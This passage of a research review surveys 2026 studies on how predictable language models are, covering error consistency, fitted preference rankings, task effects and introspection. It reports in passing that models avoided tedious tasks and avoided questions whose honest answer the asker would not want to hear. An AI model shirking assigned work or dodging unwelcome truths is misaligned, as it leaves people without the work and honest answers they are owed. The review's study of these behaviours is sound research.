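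The critics are right about the word, and Sohl-Dickstein's argument about goals needs a further step. A chess engine that picks at random among winning moves always has the same goal, even though its moves vary a great deal. Hägele and colleagues measured how much answers and test results varied. To show that a model has no stable goal, they would have to show that the outcomes it brings about also vary in a setting where it could pursue a goal of its own.

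### Do newer models repeat their mistakes?

The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from the summer of 2025. Newer studies have mostly examined the simpler question of whether a model that fails once will fail again.

In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, models attempted each task three times. When a data-science mistake occurred in at least one run, it occurred in all three 52 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for reasoning mistakes and 8 per cent for technical failures. If a mistake had an even chance of occurring on each run, that figure would be only one in seven. A figure of 52 per cent requires a chance of about 80 per cent on each run. The data-science mistakes therefore look largely systematic, and an observer who has seen one should expect it again.

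*MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, using two sets of documents for each question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to answer wrongly on the second set if it had answered wrongly on the first. The ratio ranged from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for a Gemini model. *MortarBench* concludes that most of the errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

The ratio can't show this by itself. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of error on nine tenths of the questions and a 50 per cent chance on the rest. Its ratio will be about 12, even though most of its errors occur on questions it gets right only half the time. A high ratio does show that errors are concentrated on particular questions, so an observer can learn which questions the model is likely to get wrong, even without being able to predict the wrong answer.

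Some errors also have a predictable direction, so an observer who knows it can correct for them. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that all the models it tested tended to forecast scientific advances later than they happened. The typical error ranged from four months to more than two years, depending on the model.

*CLASHarness* (2026) covers the newest models. It tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on tasks that involve operating a computer. Each task has several checks. Models passed all the checks, or failed at least four, more often than they would if the checks failed independently. This shows that mistakes within one attempt tend to occur together, but it doesn't show whether a second attempt would contain the same mistakes.

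None of these studies tested whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues came closest by comparing tasks of different difficulty. As the general-assistant tasks got harder, consistency fell steadily for some models and rose steadily for others.

### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x):

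P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and the average values differ by 1, the model picks the better outcome 76 per cent of the time. If the values differ by 4, it does so 99.8 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for preference cycles among random sets of three outcomes. If a model chose at random, a quarter of the sets would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. The larger models also had stronger preferences, and the researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

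They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picks the first option therefore counts as indifferent, even though an observer who knows the order could predict every choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that several models strongly favoured options in one position, and accounted for this in their estimates.

Wang and colleagues also required their 20 models to do the task or answer the question they picked, and cycles were again rarer in more capable models. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions with an honest answer that the person asking wouldn't want to hear. The estimates imply that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

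A third study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), fitted values to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini. These values correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. This is good evidence that a ranking usefully summarises what a model chooses, at least when the new questions are similar to the old ones.

### Where the ranking breaks down

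Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are often easy to rank. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made the test harder by using outcomes that were close together. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes.

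Suppose a model compares each version of an outcome, on a "ladder" from worse to better, with the same alternative. If its choices fit one ranking, it should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the 16 model configurations met this standard in only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons between a ladder and another outcome. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, so ambiguity in the ladders doesn't explain the result.

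The standard is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. With six steps to a ladder, a failure rate of about 8 per cent per step would produce the 59.5 per cent. Knowing the position on the ladder also helped predict choices the researchers had kept back. An observer can therefore expect a model to follow the general trend but shouldn't rely on it to get every neighbouring pair right.

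Ajayi and colleagues disagree with Mazeika and colleagues about the effect of model size. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met the standard more often than GPT-5.4, both without reasoning (54 per cent against 41) and with it (74 per cent against 59). Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, at 80 per cent. Part of its lead may come from changing its choices less than the other models did, because a model also meets the standard if its choices don't change at all along the ladder.

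*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed the task around the choice instead. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. A related experiment on countries compared this change with smaller ones in Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

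The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed from one task to another, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two of the tasks. Exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life, also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in that region when the task was a school essay, but it did so for none of them when no task was stated.

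An observer can treat the surrounding task like the mode of an autopilot and learn a separate ranking of outcomes for each task. Specifying a ranking of 50 outcomes takes about 214 bits, so five rankings take at most 1,071 bits. Specifying an arbitrary choice for every pair of outcomes in all five tasks would take 6,125 bits. This approach is difficult because people use language models for far more than five tasks, and nobody has a list of the ones that matter.

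Numbers may generally be less dependable than rankings. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined programs that use a language model to turn a person's description of their tastes into dollar values. It concluded that no single stable set of values could produce the model's judgements.

### How can choices be steady when work is not?

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still give a different answer each time it tries a hard problem. One reason is that choosing between two outcomes takes few steps, and the outcomes are often far apart in value, so a little noise rarely reverses the choice. A hard problem takes many steps, and a small early difference can change the later ones. If each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of departing from the model's usual course, only about 37 per cent of runs will follow that course to the end.

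The models in Wang and colleagues' study could show both patterns in one trial. A model might always choose a scientific task over a real-estate task but do the scientific task differently each time, so an observer could predict which task it would choose but not the work it would produce.

The opposite also happens. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiments, most models picked the same side in nearly all of the 20 trials for each pair, but their choices still violated the order of the ladder. An observer can detect this contradiction only by comparing different pairs, not by running more trials of the same pair.

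### Predicting from goals

An observer who takes the intentional stance towards a language model can treat the fitted values as the model's goals. These values predict the model's choices well, and Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the values predict anything else.

The researchers asked models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. If the ranking reflected what the model was trying to bring about, the work should have been better in the first version. Judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the work from the first version 51.2 per cent of the time, with a margin of error that included 50 per cent.

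The models were able to do better work, since judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well. The models also responded to the sponsor. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, judges preferred the work to that from a prompt with no sponsor only 40 per cent of the time. The models may not have believed in the more ordinary prizes, or may already have been making as much effort as they make without encouragement. Either way, an observer who knows a model's ranking can predict what it will pick from a list but has no reason to expect more effort for the outcomes near the top. Even if a goal does guide the model, the bounds described earlier show that several actions may still be possible in a new environment.

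### Predicting from training

Another approach is to ask what training has prepared the model to do, much as someone taking Dennett's design stance asks what a machine is for. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) sets out this approach for language models, breaking the problem a model has to solve into the training task (predicting the next word), the training text, and the model's architecture.

This leads to predictions that an observer would not make about a person. For example, a person who can use rot-13, a simple code that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, can also move letters by 12 places. But rot-13 is far more common on the internet than the other versions, so an observer should expect a model trained on internet text to be better at it than at a 12-place shift. The same reasoning suggests that a model will make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unusual piece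 of text.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether observers can predict a model's preferences from how it was trained and who developed it. Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, and the models Wang and colleagues studied did prefer questions they could answer helpfully and avoid those that might lead to harm. But developers also reward models for doing tedious work, and these models avoided it when they could. Nothing obvious in training explained why they ranked real-estate tasks so low, either. In Trhlik and colleagues' study of countries, models from France, China and the United States all leaned towards poorer countries on subjective questions, so the developer's location would have been little help in predicting their answers.

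Observers can also use training to explain almost any result after seeing it. Ajayi and colleagues found more broken ladders on religion and personal freedom than on other subjects, and suggested that the models had learned from text in which people disagree about these two. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. Someone could test it by first measuring the disagreement in a body of text and then predicting which ladders would break.

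### Asking the model, or one like it

An observer can also ask a model what it would do. If the model predicts its own behavior better than other models can, this might show that being similar to an agent helps in predicting it, as simulation theory claims.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. Binder and colleagues argued that a model must have access to information about itself that outsiders lack.

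Critics offered a simpler explanation. They found that models predict each other better the more similar they are, and a model is most similar to itself. After they controlled for similarity, being the same model gave no further advantage. If the critics are right, the result still supports using simulation, because a close relative of a model can predict it almost as well as the model itself can. But if Binder and colleagues are right, even the best outside observer will miss something that the model could report.

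*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test. A model writes a sentence at a high or low temperature and then judges which it was. A second copy of the model and several different models make the same judgement from only the prompt and the sentence. The first model has special access only if it does better than all of them. Otherwise, it may just be judging by how random the sentence looks, which any reader could do.

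Other evidence for special access is weak. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no sign of it in models' knowledge of grammar or in their predictions of words. It also notes that earlier models showed strong signs of introspection only after special training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus predicted their own outputs fairly well even without such training. But when two rules fitted a situation equally well, models barely beat chance at predicting which one they would follow.

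*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, could learn to predict its own answers from training that included no prediction questions. The researchers trained it to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. When they then asked what its first word would be, it was often right, and it couldn't have worked out random words from general knowledge. But anyone with the list of words could have made the same predictions, so the result shows that the model can report what it has learned, but doesn't show that it knows something outsiders can't.

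An observer with access to the model can run it beforehand on the same input instead of relying on its introspection. Suppose the model gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time. A single trial run will match the next answer 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the observer runs the model many times and predicts the more common answer, they will be right 80 per cent of the time, which is the limit. The trial runs have to use the same version of the model and the same surrounding task, since Trhlik and colleagues showed how much the task can matter.

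An observer without access to a system can use a similar model to predict it. In Wang and colleagues' study, two models' rankings of question types typically had a correlation of about 0.8. For occupational tasks it was 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models had almost unrelated rankings. Models tended to resemble others of similar ability, so an observer should choose a stand-in about as capable as the system being predicted.

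### Which results cover the models of 2026?

| Finding | Newest models tested | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Errors vary more when reasoning is longer (Hägele and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | Not retested on models of 2026 |
| Success varies between identical runs (Rabanser and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Holds on two sets of tasks |
| More capable models have fewer cycles (Mazeika and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Holds for cycles; the ladders of Ajayi and colleagues show no such trend |
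| The surrounding task changes preferences (Trhlik and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One study of five models |
| Preferred outcomes don't improve a model's work (Zhou and Ackerman) | GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1 | One study of seven models |
| Models do better when the right answer is common text (*Embers of Autoregression*) | Models of 2023 | None of the 2026 studies above repeated the tests |
| Models predict themselves better than others do (Binder and colleagues) | Models of 2024 | Disputed, and not retested on the strongest models of 2026 |

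The studies of preferences don't cover the newest models. *CLASHarness* did include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but an observer can't use its results to estimate how often either model would repeat an answer.
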